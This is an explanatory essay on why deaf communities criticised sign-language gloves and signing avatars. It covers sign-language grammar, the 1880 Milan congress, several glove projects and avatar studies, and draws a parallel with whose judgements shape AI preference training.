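# Why Deaf Communities Rejected Sign-Language Translation Technologies, and What This Teaches About Collecting Human Preferences for AI

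## Sign languages, deaf communities and how AI models learn from human judgements

Sign-language translation technologies are devices and programs meant to translate between signing and text or speech. Engineers, most of them hearing people who do not sign, have worked on them since the 1980s. They have built gloves with sensors, animated figures that sign, and software that reads signing from video. Deaf people have criticised much of this work and refused some of it outright. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) reports that one prominent online deaf community has for years banned every post proposing an invention to "help" deaf people. But the paper also notes that some deaf people hope AI will spare them some of the effort of requesting and working with interpreters.

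"Rejection" can therefore mean several things. A deaf person may turn down a product because it translates badly. Another may object to its purpose, such as replacing human interpreters. A third may accept its quality and purpose but object that hearing people designed it without consulting any deaf people. The dispute also extends beyond sign languages, because companies train general-purpose AI models on people's judgements, and those people are often not the ones whose lives the models will change.

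### How sign languages carry meaning

Sign languages are natural languages that can express whatever a spoken language can. They have their own vocabularies and grammars rather than copying the speech around them. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language are unrelated, and people who know only one cannot follow the other, according to *Iconicity and Sign Lexical Acquisition*, even though English is spoken around both. There are more than 200 national sign languages, about 40% of them legally recognized, according to the World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions*. Other counts differ because there is no settled way to divide one sign language from the next. *A Scoping Review of Literacy Interventions Using Signed Languages* gives a range of 150 to 300.

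Just as a spoken word is made up of sounds, a sign is made up of a hand shape, a palm direction, a location and a movement. Changing one of these produces a different sign, just as changing one consonant turns "mat" into "bat". The number of hands can matter too. The ASL signs for "yellow" and "play" differ only in whether one hand moves or two (Loos, German and Meier, 2022, *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*).

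Speech is largely a single stream of sounds, while a signer can use both hands, the face, the head and the torso at the same time to express different parts of a message. In German Sign Language, a person can sign "good" with the hands while the mouth silently forms the German word for "all". Signers also use the space in front of them as part of the grammar. They can assign a person to a spot in the air and point back to it later, or change the direction of a verb to show who does what to whom.

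Some signs have no fixed form. To describe a vehicle spiralling downwards, English uses separate words for the vehicle, the spiralling and the direction. An ASL signer shows all three at once by taking the handshape that stands for vehicles and moving it in circles while lowering it. Linguists call this a classifier construction, a type of depicting sign, which shows the shape, position or motion of things. No dictionary can list all depicting signs, because the signer fits each one to the event, so a machine that matches hand movements against a stored list of words has no entry for the spiralling vehicle. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2027) cites a study finding that established vocabulary may make up less than 60% of what signers produce. The rest includes depicting, pointing and spelling out names letter by letter.

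Facial expressions cause a different difficulty. Linguists often write signing down in glosses, which are labels for signs that borrow words from a spoken language, usually in capitals. *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent's Affective and Linguistic Expressions* gives the ASL example YOU LIKE FISH. If the signer's eyebrows stay raised for the whole sentence, it means "Do you like fish?" Without the raised eyebrows, the same three signs make a statement. English would change the word order or tone of voice, whereas ASL keeps the order and marks the question with the face. A program that maps each hand sign to a word prints "you like fish" both times, so when a pharmacist asks whether a customer has taken the tablets, the translation says that the customer has. Such a program can also miss a question word. MIDDLE NAME YOU, signed with furrowed brows, means "What is your middle name?",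 but no hand sign corresponds to "what".

This use of the face, head and body for grammar is called non-manual marking, and adding an eyebrow detector to the program would not capture it. Benitez-Quiroz, Gökgöz and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language*, filmed 15 deaf native signers and annotated 2,347 clips for movements of the brows, mouth, eyelids and head. Raised brows appeared in 92.3% of the yes/no questions and 89.1% of the hypothetical sentences, the kind that begin with "if" in English. Timing can distinguish the two, for instance whether the head moves down just as the brows finish rising.

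The rule also doesn't hold reliably across sign languages. In *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)*, Oomen, Esselink and Roelofsen (2026) used role play to prompt signers to ask yes/no questions, varying what the signer expected to hear and what the situation suggested. Signers raised their eyebrows inconsistently and lowered them fairly often. The researchers propose that the main question marker in Dutch Sign Language is a forward lean of the head or body.

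Glosses let a linguist who does not know the language follow an example, ideally with the video alongside. But a gloss such as YOU LIKE FISH is neither good English nor a full record of what the signer did. Glosses capture pointing and depicting signs especially badly. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) complain in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* that many engineers treat glosses as translations, a habit that has shaped the data used to train sign-language software.

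### Who deaf people are

There is no official count of deaf people. The World Federation of the Deaf, which unites national deaf associations, cites a World Health Organization figure of around 430 million people with hearing loss and estimates that more than 70 million, or roughly one in six, belong to signing communities. The rest include hard-of-hearing people who rely on speech, hearing aids or captions, and a very large group who lost their hearing late in life. In older US figures from Mitchell (2005), more than half of the people with hearing loss or deafness were 65 or older, and fewer than 4% were children. People who go deaf at seventy have usually spent their lives speaking and reading, so they have little use for a program that reads signing. Engineers who quote 430 million as the market for a signing glove are mostly counting people who don't sign.

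Signers come to sign language in different ways. Desai and colleagues, who are all deaf or hard of hearing, write that about 95% of deaf children come from hearing families. This is consistent with *Chasing the mythical ten percent* (Mitchell and Karchmer, 2004), which investigated the basis of the common claim that one deaf person in ten has a deaf parent. It found that fewer than 5% of deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils in American special education had a parent known to be deaf. The data cover one country and one kind of schooling around the year 2000, and some of the remaining parents were hard of hearing, so the 95% figure is approximate, though the majority is large.

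Most languages pass from parent to child at home, but most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Doctors often advise these parents against signing. As a result, many deaf children encounter a sign language late, from other deaf people, or never encounter one, and hearing adults make that choice for them. Deaf people's signing therefore varies, and some of it differs from textbook descriptions of fluent signing.

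Most sign languages have no widely used written form, so signers commonly learn to read and write another language, some of them with difficulty. Engineers often wrongly assume that deaf signers have no language in common with hearing people. In a single day, a deaf person might sign, type, lip-read, gesture and follow captions, depending on who they are with. Desai and colleagues argue that any new device will at first be a small supplement to habits that already work. Some deaf people write "Deaf" with a capital to mark a cultural identity. Researchers increasingly use lowercase for everyone, partly because access to deaf culture depends on luck.

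### From the Milan congress to "nothing about us without us"

For a century before anyone built a signing glove, hearing educators decided how deaf people should communicate. Their best-known decisions came in September 1880, at a congress in Milan whose 164 members were nearly all hearing. The congress voted 160 to 4 that teachers should prefer speech to signs, and then 150 to 16 that they should prefer the "pure oral method", in which pupils speak and lip-read and do not sign. *Milan 1880*, published by Deaf History - Europe, gives these tallies, though the second adds up to 166 votes, more than the number of members.

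Edward Miner Gallaudet, who was on the losing side, sharply criticised the congress in *The Milan Convention*. He wrote that 87 members came from Italy and 56 from France, and that two schools in Milan held 46 seats between them. The five Americans represented 51 schools with over 6,000 pupils, more than all the other delegates put together, but the two local schools could outvote them by nine to one. He was equally unimpressed by the evidence, which the Milan schools presented by demonstrating their pupils' speech to visitors for two days before the congress. Gallaudet noticed that some pupils began to answer before the examiner had finished the question. The teachers chose who would speak and for how long, and they did not tell the audience which children had learned to talk before losing their hearing.

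Gallaudet ran a college for deaf students in Washington and wanted schools to combine speech with signs, so he was not a neutral observer. But his complaint about the demonstrations holds whichever method one favors, because a visitor who watches a handpicked pupil give a rehearsed answer learns little about how the method serves the other pupils. He also reported that members of a French religious order told people privately that signs were indispensable. None of them voted that way, and the banking family that championed the oral method had paid for their journey.

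The Milan resolutions were worded as preferences, and a congress of teachers had no power to ban sign language. Writers today, including Tang and Piper, still often describe the vote as a ban. Gallaudet already read the two resolutions together as forbidding signs in teaching, however, and many schools acted accordingly. Signing in education then declined rapidly, and generations of deaf children went without a language they could fully take in, according to the World Federation of the Deaf's *Recognition by UNESCO Memory of the World* (2024). The organisers' successors did not reject the resolutions until 2010, and participants in the International Congress on the Education of the Deaf (2025) renounced them "fully and unequivocally", 145 years after the vote.

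The scholarly case against Milan came earlier. In the 1960s the linguist William Stokoe showed that ASL has the structure of a language, with signs built from a limited set of parts that can be recombined. Until then most hearing scholars had thought signing was a crude substitute for speech. Later brain research supported him. *New Perspectives on the Neurobiology of Sign Languages* (Emmorey, 2021) recounts that by 2000 researchers had established that the same key regions of the left hemisphere support signed and spoken languages. Even so, some schools taught systems such as Signing Exact English, which takes signs from ASL and combines them according to the rules of English. Tang and Piper compare it to translating the French for seventy as "sixty-ten".

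In 1977 Tom Humphries named this attitude audism, the belief that being able to hear, or behaving like someone who hears, makes a person superior. The first Milan resolution, with its "incontestable superiority of speech over signs", is a very clear example. People can hold this belief without ill will. The delegates thought they were restoring deaf people to society, and an engineer who sets out to "give deaf people a voice" may be just as sincere while assuming that a person who signs does not already have one.

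Deaf organisations answer with a slogan from the wider disability movement, "nothing about us without us". In *Nothing About Us Without Us*, Charlton (1998) reports first hearing it in South Africa in 1993 from two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who had heard it from an Eastern European speaker at a conference. The International Congress on the Education of the Deaf links it to Article 4.3 of the United Nations disability convention, which requires governments to consult and involve disabled people in decisions that concern them.

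How much the slogan demands is debatable. A company could claim to satisfy it by showing a finished product to a few deaf testers. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of hearing and deaf researchers, consider that far from enough. They argue that deaf people should lead projects or hold paid roles in them from the start, with a say over methods and release. Desai and colleagues want deaf researchers to set the agenda for the whole field, but warn that this leadership can become token or go to deaf people who already have the most education and influence.

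### How preference training works

Most sign-language software learns from videos that people have labelled or subtitled. The AI models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This makes them fluent but not reliably helpful, because the collection contains both good and bad advice and the models can continue either. They then go through preference training, which uses human opinion more directly than labelling or subtitling does.

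Developers then gather comparisons. Say a receptionist asks how a clinic should prepare for a deaf patient. The model produces two answers. One recommends speaking slowly and keeping a notepad at hand, and the other recommends asking the patient what they prefer and booking an interpreter if they want one. A person reads both and picks the better one. The developers repeat this with many people and many thousands of questions. The people who choose are called the annotator pool. They may be contractors, specialists or ordinary users, and may or may not include anyone who has been a deaf patient. The developers usually record the choice but little or nothing about the reasons for it.

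People cannot read every answer a model might give, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the answers they passed over. It can then score answers that no person has seen. The score predicts what the annotators would have liked, but the reward model has no independent information about what would have worked at the clinic.

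In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and repeated training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the model tends to produce strange answers that score well but aren't useful. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the human comparisons, but human choices still determine which answers it learns to produce.

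Human choices now supply only part of the feedback. Developers also write down principles and have an AI model judge which of two answers follows them better. In constitutional AI, an early version that Anthropic described in 2022, a model replaced people in judging whether answers were harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. The method is cheaper and faster than hiring annotators, and outsiders can read and dispute a written principle more easily than a large set of unexplained choices. People still have to write the principles, and the AI judge applies them using what it learned from earlier human text and choices.

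An AI model trained in this way may advise affected users, meaning people whose lives its behaviour changes, whether or not anyone consulted them. The delegates at Milan were in much the same position as an annotator pool. They compared two methods on behalf of deaf children after watching a demonstration that one side had arranged, and schools acted on their verdict. It matters whom the makers of a signing glove or a chatbot consult, what they ask, and how much power those people have over the result, just as it did at the congress.

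## Sign-language gloves

A sign-language glove has sensors that measure how the wearer's fingers bend and, in many designs, how the hand moves. A computer compares the readings with stored signs, then displays or speaks the matching words. Engineers have repeatedly announced such gloves, often presenting them as new. Deaf people have objected to them since at least 2003, and better sensors would address only some of their objections.

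### From data entry to SignAloud

The first sign-language glove was designed for entering data into a computer, not for helping deaf people. Erard (2017), in *Why Sign-Language Gloves Don't Help Deaf People*, an article for *The Atlantic*, traces the idea to Gary Grimes, a Bell Labs engineer who invented the glove in 1983. The wearer entered data with the American manual alphabet, the 26 hand gestures ASL signers use to spell names and English words. Five years later, James Kramer and Larry Leifer of Stanford University announced a "talking glove" for conversations between deaf and hearing people. The system cost $3,500, not including the glove.

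In 2001 Ryan Patterson, a high-school student in Colorado, fitted ten sensors to a leather golf glove and had a computer display the letters he fingerspelled. He won the top prize at an international science fair and a $100,000 scholarship. The press office of a US government health institute praised his "translating glove" and did not mention until the end that it handled only single letters. *Glove Won't Speak for the Deaf* (Batista, 2003) reported that some deaf people distrusted a machine limited to a few hundred words and were ambivalent about technology meant to "fix" them.

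Sign-language gloves kept winning prizes. In 2012, a Ukrainian student team won $25,000 in a Microsoft competition with gloves called EnableTalk. The students were surprised that nobody was selling such a device, and said that hearing-impaired athletes at their school had confirmed the need for one (quoted in Patheos' *EnableTalk Gloves Worn on the Wrong Hand?*). Gloves from Cornell, Mexico City and London followed. Erard wrote that by 2017, no such project had brought a product to market.

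SignAloud caused the biggest argument. Its inventors, Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, were second-year students at the University of Washington, one in business administration and the other in aerospace engineering. In April 2016 they won a $10,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize, and the University of Washington (2016) announced that their gloves could translate sign language into text or speech. Azodi called the gloves an "easy-to-use bridge" between ASL signers and everyone else. He had himself relied on non-verbal communication until he was seven, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Two undergrads invent gloves that translate sign language into speech*.

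The announcement provoked a six-page open letter to the press office from three of the university's teachers: Lance Forshay, who ran the ASL program; Kristi Winter, who taught ASL; and Emily M. Bender, a linguist. They wrote that they had no quarrel with the two students, Azodi and Pryor, and that the students' technology was interesting and might help people. Nineteen colleagues and both students endorsed the letter.

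The letter is dated May 23, 2016, and discusses SignAloud throughout, but some later accounts, such as FashNerd's *Should the Development of a Technology-Based on a Sign Language Be Constituted*, describe it as a reply to a different glove, which Darren Lipomi's group at the University of California, San Diego, presented in July 2017. The mix-up probably began when Carol Padden, a deaf linguist and a dean at San Diego, passed the letter to the dean of Lipomi's school after his glove made the news.

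### How a glove turns a sign into a word

Lipomi's glove is the easiest to understand because it translates only the letters of the alphabet. According to UC San Diego, the team glued nine stretchable sensors over the knuckles of a leather sports glove, two on each finger and one on the thumb. Bending a knuckle stretches the sensor and changes its electrical resistance. A circuit board at the wrist records a straight knuckle as 0 and a bent one as 1, which gives a nine-digit code that stands for a letter.

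Nine binary digits allow 512 codes, far more than the alphabet needs, but some letters still share a code. I and J use the same handshape, and J adds a stroke of the little finger. A glove that senses only bent knuckles cannot distinguish them, so it also needs a motion sensor.

To recognize whole signs, engineers usually replace the table of codes with a classifier, a program that sorts readings into a fixed list of labels. The term is unrelated to the classifier constructions of sign-language grammar. People wear the glove and make each sign many times, and the program learns each sign's typical pattern of readings. When somebody later makes a sign, the glove sends its readings to a phone or computer, the program picks the label that fits best, and a speech program reads it aloud. If the sign isn't on the list, the listener hears the wrong word or nothing.

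Sign-language gloves have often recognized only a small number of signs. *Sensor Fusion of Motion-Based Sign Language Interpretation with Deep Learning* describes one glove that combined five bend sensors with a gyroscope, which senses rotation, and identified 20 moving gestures with 86.67% accuracy. Another glove used an accelerometer and recognized 50 signs of Chinese Sign Language with over 91% accuracy.

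Even with motion sensors, gloves don't capture much of the signing. Bend sensors don't detect the hand's location, as Francie Manhardt points out in Donders Wonders' *Sign language gloves*, and no sensor on the hand can detect what the face, mouth or torso is doing.

### The UCLA glove and its 98.63%

In June 2020 a group led by Jun Chen, a bioengineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in *Nature Electronics* on a glove that partly addressed these complaints. Its sensors are stretchable conducting yarns running the length of each finger. The researchers also stuck sensors between the testers' eyebrows and beside their mouths to pick up facial expressions. Four deaf ASL users tested the system, repeating each gesture 15 times, according to UCLA Samueli's *Wearable-Tech Glove Translates Sign Language into Speech in Real Time* (2020), a release from the university's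 engineering school. A phone spoke the translations aloud at about one word per second.

According to the release, the system recognises 660 signs, including every letter and the digits 0 to 9. *A Wearable Sign-to-Speech Translation System*, the researchers' own summary, instead describes 660 "acquired" hand gestures, analysed with a recognition rate of 98.63% in less than a second each. That could mean 660 recordings rather than 660 different signs. Four people making 11 signs 15 times each would produce exactly 660 recordings, whereas testing 660 signs in the same way would have required 39,600. The smaller vocabulary looks likelier, though it is hard to reconcile with the release, since the letters and digits alone make 36 signs.

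On either reading, 98.63% is the share of gestures that the program labelled correctly. The testers repeated items from a prepared list, which is much easier for a program to handle than a conversation. If errors fell at random, the program would label a sequence of ten signs without a mistake about 87% of the time, and its output would still be a list of labels rather than an English sentence. There were also too few testers. DeafDigest (2020), a news digest for deaf readers, asked why a team in Los Angeles, which has many deaf residents, had tried the glove on only four of them. Signing varies from person to person, so results from four people are weak evidence of how well the glove would work for others.

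Chen told the student newspaper that the glove cost about $50 to make in the laboratory and needed another three to five years of work on its accuracy before anyone could sell it (Danesh, 2020, *Glove developed by UCLA researchers translates American Sign Language to speech*).

That August, the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Hill publishes article in 'Nature'* (2020) announced Joseph Hill's article "Do deaf communities actually want sign language gloves?" Hill teaches in the institute's department of ASL and interpreting education, and his article appeared in *Nature Electronics*, the journal that had published the UCLA glove paper. A recognition rate can't answer his question, because a glove could label every sign correctly and still be one that few signers would choose to wear.

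### The missing grammar

Forshay, Winter and Bender began their letter with linguistics. They wrote that the ASL signs for "late" and "not yet" differ only in facial expression, so a glove cannot distinguish them. If a signer answers "not yet" when asked whether a parcel has arrived, the glove may translate the answer as "late". In some two-handed signs, a signer can also use a nearby object, such as a table, in place of one hand, and a glove cannot sense that object.

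They had also shown the SignAloud demonstration video to deaf signers. Jeremy Quiroga, a deaf artist and interpreter who taught ASL at a college, said he could not understand the signing until he turned on the captions. Michael Ratzlaff, a deaf classroom assistant, thought signers would have to rearrange their ASL into English word order to make the gloves work. If he was right, signers would have to stop using ASL while wearing the gloves.

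In Smithsonian magazine's *Sign Language Translating Devices Are Cool. But Are They Useful?*, Christian Vogler of Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, says that such devices don't translate at all. He explains that they recognise hand signs and attach an English word to each, which loses the grammar. The output is a string of these words read aloud. Vogler was talking about a camera-based system, so removing the glove does not by itself solve the problem.

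Many engineers have tried to recognise fingerspelled letters rather than whole signs. Wu, Seo and colleagues write in *Full-Fiber Auxetic-Interlaced Yarn Sensor for Sign-Language Translation Glove* (2022) that a system for English must recognise all 26 letters of the alphabet. But fingerspelling has only a narrow role in ASL, and a deaf person who wants to spell out an English sentence can already type it on a phone.

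The inventors have mostly conceded this objection. Azodi told NPR (2016) that he and Pryor had "by no means" dealt with the complexity of ASL, and that they were now working more closely with people who use it. UCLA's face sensors are a partial answer. A patch between the eyebrows might detect a frown, but it won't detect the forward lean that may be the main question marker in Dutch Sign Language. Adding more sensors also means the signer has to wear more equipment.

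Forshay, Winter and Bender wrote that the gloves' failure to work as advertised was "not the biggest problem". They did not mean their linguistic criticism as a list of parts to add to the gloves, though engineers can read it that way.

### Who does the work, and who gets an answer

The critics were more troubled by who has to make the effort. The signer puts on the gloves, connects the equipment and signs in a way the computer can follow, while the hearing person only has to listen. The critics called the gloves a convenience for hearing people. They saw the "bridge" as one more example of audism, because it assumed that deaf people should be the ones to adapt.

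Other deaf critics say much the same. Julie Hochgesang, a linguist at Gallaudet who uses ASL, told CNN that inventions like the UCLA glove "put the communication burden on deaf people", in comments that Fox News repeated. In *Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools*, Lu (2016) described watching the SignAloud video spread across hearing friends' Facebook pages. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sign language translation gloves*, Lu argued that hearing people already have every tool they need to communicate with deaf people, if they would only learn to use them.

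The engineers' descriptions of the problem support this complaint. Chen's group wrote that people who don't know sign language have difficulty understanding signing. Hearing people have this difficulty, but the group put the sensors on the signer. *Optimization of Knitted Strain Sensor Structures*, a 2025 paper on a glove for Korean Sign Language, gives the same justification in nearly the same words.

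Pryor defended the gloves as light enough for everyday use, like hearing aids or contact lenses. Deaf people already make most of the effort when they type, lip-read or gesture to someone who can't sign, so a light glove might reduce that effort, depending on what they would otherwise use. Gabrielle Hodge, a deaf researcher at University College London, called the UCLA glove "redundant", since signers can type into a phone that speaks the text, or use pen and paper. Her argument is convincing for people who write the local language comfortably. It is weaker for signers who find writing difficult, who would gain the most from a device that could actually turn signing into speech.

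Those signers would still have trouble understanding the reply, because the gloves only translate signs into speech. If a customer wearing SignAloud gloves asks a pharmacist how often to take a medicine, the pharmacist answers out loud, and the customer still has to read lips or ask for a note. Leahy, a deaf ASL user, wrote *The tech industry can do better* soon after the SignAloud prize and considers this the wrong half of the conversation to work on. Deaf people have long had ways to express themselves to hearing people, Leahy writes, and their main concern is understanding the speech around them. Rachel Kolb, a deaf doctoral student whom Erard interviewed, said her friends dream of glasses that would caption everything hearing people say.

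Engineers could fix this more easily than the grammar, by captioning the reply on the phone that already plays the glove's speech output. But most deaf people can have a two-way conversation without a glove, using a phone that captions speech and reads typed text aloud.

The lack of translation from speech into sign doesn't matter for people who can hear but not speak. Hadeel Ayoub, who developed the BrightSign glove in London, said in The Star's *Talking gloves, tactile windows* (2018) that her dream was to "give a voice to those who can't speak". That description of the glove makes sense for a hearing child who signs because he cannot talk, but not for a deaf signer.

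### Prizes, credit and the "disability dongle"

The letter's other serious charge was cultural appropriation, which it described as a dominant group taking elements of a minority's culture for its own benefit. The students had won a prize and a great deal of publicity for work on ASL, and the university had used the story to promote itself, both without involving deaf people. The letter placed this in a long history of hearing people making money from deaf people's language while schools forbade deaf children to use it. Hochgesang asked Erard why anyone should bother with "silly gloves" while deaf people couldn't get decent access to communication at the doctor's.

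It is hard to say how much the gloves took from anyone. Jisc's *AI Sign Language Translation*, a 2025 guide for British colleges and universities, reports a view that the attention and funding were unearned and may have distracted from projects led by deaf people. But the money behind SignAloud was a $10,000 prize for student inventors, and nothing suggests that a deaf-led project would otherwise have received it. The complaint about credit is better supported. The university publicised the device as translating ASL without first asking its own ASL teachers, and Forshay told Erard that he felt "somehow betrayed".

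Disabled critics call inventions of this sort "disability dongles". Liz Jackson's *A Community Response to a #DisabilityDongle* (2019) defines a disability dongle as a well-meant, elegant and useless solution to "a problem we never knew we had". A dongle is a small adaptor, and Jackson's joke is that the device adapts the disabled person to everybody else's equipment. She developed the idea with Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams in *Disability Dongle* (2022), published on CASTAC's anthropology blog. The article's illustration shows sign-language gloves beside a stair-climbing wheelchair.

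Their main example is a vibrating shoe for blind people, which different teams have repeatedly announced as new. They argue that such a product mainly serves to reassure non-disabled people, through news stories and prize ceremonies, that design is taking care of disability, and that it hardly matters whether anyone wears the shoe. The gloves fit this pattern closely. In 2012 the EnableTalk team was surprised that nobody was selling a sign-language glove, an invention first announced in 1988. The gloves fit Jackson's definition less well, because deaf people already know that most hearing people can't sign. But gloves address the part of this problem for which deaf people already have workable solutions.

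Jackson, Haagaard and Williams argue that consulting disabled people does not necessarily break the cycle. Designers still choose whom to invite, what to ask and which answers count, and then cite the participants as proof that the product is wanted. EnableTalk's athletes may be an example, since the public learned only that they agreed. Taken to its limit, the argument would make every project unacceptable, whether or not disabled people took part. A fairer test is whether the people consulted could have changed or stopped the plan.

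Erard thinks engineers keep coming back to gloves because they are ignorant of sign languages and because of how they learn to solve problems. He cites Gary Downey, who studies engineering education and found that students learn to work on the mathematical part of a problem and treat its politics as given. Lipomi's project was an extreme case. He explained afterwards that he had wanted to demonstrate soft electronic materials, and had chosen the manual alphabet because its 26 standard gestures were a good technical challenge. Chen's motives were more personal. He told Danesh that when he was six, he struggled to communicate with a friend who had poor hearing.

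Several inventors took the criticism well. Lipomi added a note to his published paper to correct its wording, and urged other researchers to make sure journalists understood what a device could do. In a statement for the Washington letter, Azodi said it was not his job, as a hearing person, to decide what is accessible to deaf people. Mack and Tian, writing about ethics in accessibility research, think SignAloud could still contribute to a more complete system if researchers are honest about its limits. But they also describe a later glove whose makers did not report consulting deaf people. The makers tested it only on letters and numbers, with testers who were probably hearing.

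### What a perfect glove would leave unsolved

A glove that translated ASL into accurate English at full speed, with whatever face and body sensors that required, would resolve the linguistic objection. It would not convey the hearing person's spoken reply unless someone added captions, and the signer would still have to buy, charge and wear it. Nor would it resolve the complaint about credit, which concerns who made the glove and who benefited. A glove designed and sold by deaf engineers would address that complaint better, even if it worked poorly.

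One worry is that a better glove would give hearing people more of an excuse not to accommodate deaf people. Chen hoped that signers could talk to non-signers "without needing someone else to translate for them", which a hospital manager could easily take as a reason to stop paying for interpreters. A deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent to a survey by Northeastern University (2026) feared that hearing people would become less willing to accommodate others because they would think there was an app for it. *Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026) similarly argues that AI translation tools in general give governments and hearing people an alibi for not learning to sign. No glove has worked well enough to show whether it would have these effects. Some deaf people might also welcome a medical appointment without an interpreter in the room, if the choice were theirs each time and not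 the hospital's.

Not all deaf and hard-of-hearing people dismiss the gloves, and some have suggested better uses for the technology. Mark-Anthony Valentín, a hard-of-hearing UCLA student with deaf parents who led the campus sign-language club, told Danesh that the glove had the same weaknesses as other translation apps but might be useful once it was faster. Vogler would rather see sign recognition built into voice assistants such as Alexa, which are hard to use for people who can't or don't want to speak. A signer could ask for the weather and read the answer on a screen, and the technology would not be taking the place of a hearing person learning to sign.

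## Signing avatars in public services

A signing avatar turns written or spoken words into signing, the reverse of what gloves do. The deaf person has nothing to wear and receives the hearing person's side of the conversation, which gloves leave out. British railways now show avatars on station screens and passengers' phones. Deaf organisations accept avatars for some messages and oppose them for others, and they object when hearing officials and engineers decide which messages are suitable without involving them.

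### How text becomes signing

A railway can film a person signing fixed messages, but there are too many combinations of train, time, platform and reason for delay to film them all. An avatar could assemble these announcements as needed. *Attitudes Toward Signing Avatars Vary Depending on Hearing Status* (Quandt, Willis and colleagues, 2022) lists ease of editing among the benefits of avatars over recorded video.

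Suppose a signing avatar has to announce that the 13:20 to Hanover will leave from platform 18b. A translation program first chooses the signs and their order, and ideally also plans the facial expressions, mouth movements and use of space. An animation program then turns the plan into a moving figure. Translation between written languages doesn't need this second step because the result is text. In *The Myth of Signing Avatars*, McDonald, Wolfe and colleagues blame the slow progress of sign-language translation partly on the lack of any acceptable way to display signing, apart from interpreters on video.

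The older kind of avatar uses scripted animation. A person describes each sign in a notation, and software calculates how a cartoon-like figure should move. JASigning, which animates a character called Anna, works this way. Developers can reuse the coded signs in new sentences, but the hands move stiffly and the face barely moves. Viewers may recognise every sign and still struggle with the sentence, because human signers also vary their speed and emphasis and let one sign flow into the next.

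Motion capture copies a real person's movements instead. Quandt and colleagues recorded a native ASL signer with 16 cameras, markers on her body and hands, and a head-mounted camera pointed at her face. The result looks more natural, but cleaning up the recordings takes a lot of time and money.

The newest avatars look like real people. A model learns from videos how signers move, generates a sequence of poses, and turns them into what looks like film of a person signing. Signapse, a British company that supplies the railways, makes avatars of this kind. But realism doesn't correct translation errors. If the translation program picks the wrong sign, the avatar will still produce it fluently, and a hearing manager who approves the video won't notice.

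Much of the meaning is lost when a signing avatar doesn't mouth words. In German Sign Language, "Hanover" and "blue" have the same hand sign, and signers distinguish them only by mouthing, silently forming the word with the lips. Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* when they tested train announcements on an avatar that had no mouthing.

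### Where deaf organisations drew the line in 2018

In March 2018, the World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) issued a statement jointly with the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) on how public authorities should decide where to use avatars. WFD and WASLI (2018) accept avatars for pre-recorded, static customer information, such as where to check in at a hotel or queue at a station. They accept this use only if deaf people have advised on whether the signed sentences are appropriate and the situation does not call for interaction or live signing.

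They caution against using avatars to replace human signers, particularly for information that is live, complex or very important to deaf people's lives, such as news broadcasts and emergency or political announcements.

The statement gives four reasons why avatars could not interpret live speech accurately:

- Many words have no direct equivalent in signs, so a translator has to convey grammar and meaning instead of matching words.
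- Human interpreters prepare, and they consider what the speaker intends and what the audience needs.
- Digital collections of signs were incomplete, especially for the variants that different groups of signers use.
- Avatars translate only from speech into signing, so the deaf person cannot answer.

Larger collections and better software could weaken most of these objections. The organisations wrote about what was "currently" possible and did not rule out avatars permanently. The federation, which represents signers, put its name to the same text as the interpreters' association, so the objections are unlikely to be only an attempt to protect interpreters' jobs.

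Their distinction between static information and live interpreting is hard to apply to railway announcements. They name train stations as a suitable place for avatars, but a cancellation is not static information, and it matters a great deal to someone about to miss a connection. Much depends on how the announcement is produced. Deaf translators could check a template in which only the time, destination and platform change, which is close to a pre-recorded message. Software that translates whatever the announcer types is much closer to live interpreting.

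### How deaf and hearing signers rate avatars

Researchers were asking deaf people about avatars well before any railway used them. For *Assessing the Deaf User Perspective on Sign Language Avatars* (2011), Kipp, Nguyen and colleagues held two focus groups with eight people in total and surveyed 330 people online. When the focus groups voted on what mattered most in an avatar, facial expression got seven votes, natural movement five, and mouthing and emotion four each. Participants could imagine avatars making train announcements, but not handling complex or emotional conversations. A quarter of the online respondents feared that interpreters would lose work.

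Participants were already fairly positive about avatars, and taking part made them significantly more positive. The researchers concluded that including deaf people fosters acceptance, which is plausible because few participants knew much about avatars beforehand. But people may also come to like a technology because a friendly researcher has taken an interest in their views, and a supplier could use such sessions to win support without changing its product.

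To compare deaf and hearing signers, Quandt and colleagues at Gallaudet University surveyed 184 ASL users online: 83 deaf, 34 hard of hearing and 67 hearing. Everyone watched a human signer, a motion-capture avatar and the scripted avatar Anna. The same native signer appeared in the human videos, performed for the motion capture and coded Anna's movements, so the three differed mainly in how the signing was recorded or animated.

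Each signer produced eight single signs, such as "milk", "library" and "wedding". Participants rated on a five-point scale how easy each sign was to understand and how natural it looked. They also gave their overall impression of each signer's fluency and expression, and said whether they would trust the signer with important or personal information.

The human signer won easily. For comprehension, she scored 4.62, the motion-capture avatar 3.79 and Anna 2.62. For naturalness the scores were 4.62, 3.46 and 2.17. The differences between deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing participants were much smaller:

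| Average across all three signers | Deaf | Hard-of-hearing | Hearing | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.17 | 3.65 | 3.44 | Deaf lower than both other groups |
| Impression | 3.37 | 3.65 | 3.39 | Deaf lower than hard-of-hearing |
| Comprehension | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.86 | Deaf lower than hearing |

Deaf participants scored 0.27 points lower than hearing participants on attitude and 0.29 points lower on comprehension. The 0.02-point gap on impression is negligible, and the groups did not differ significantly overall on naturalness.

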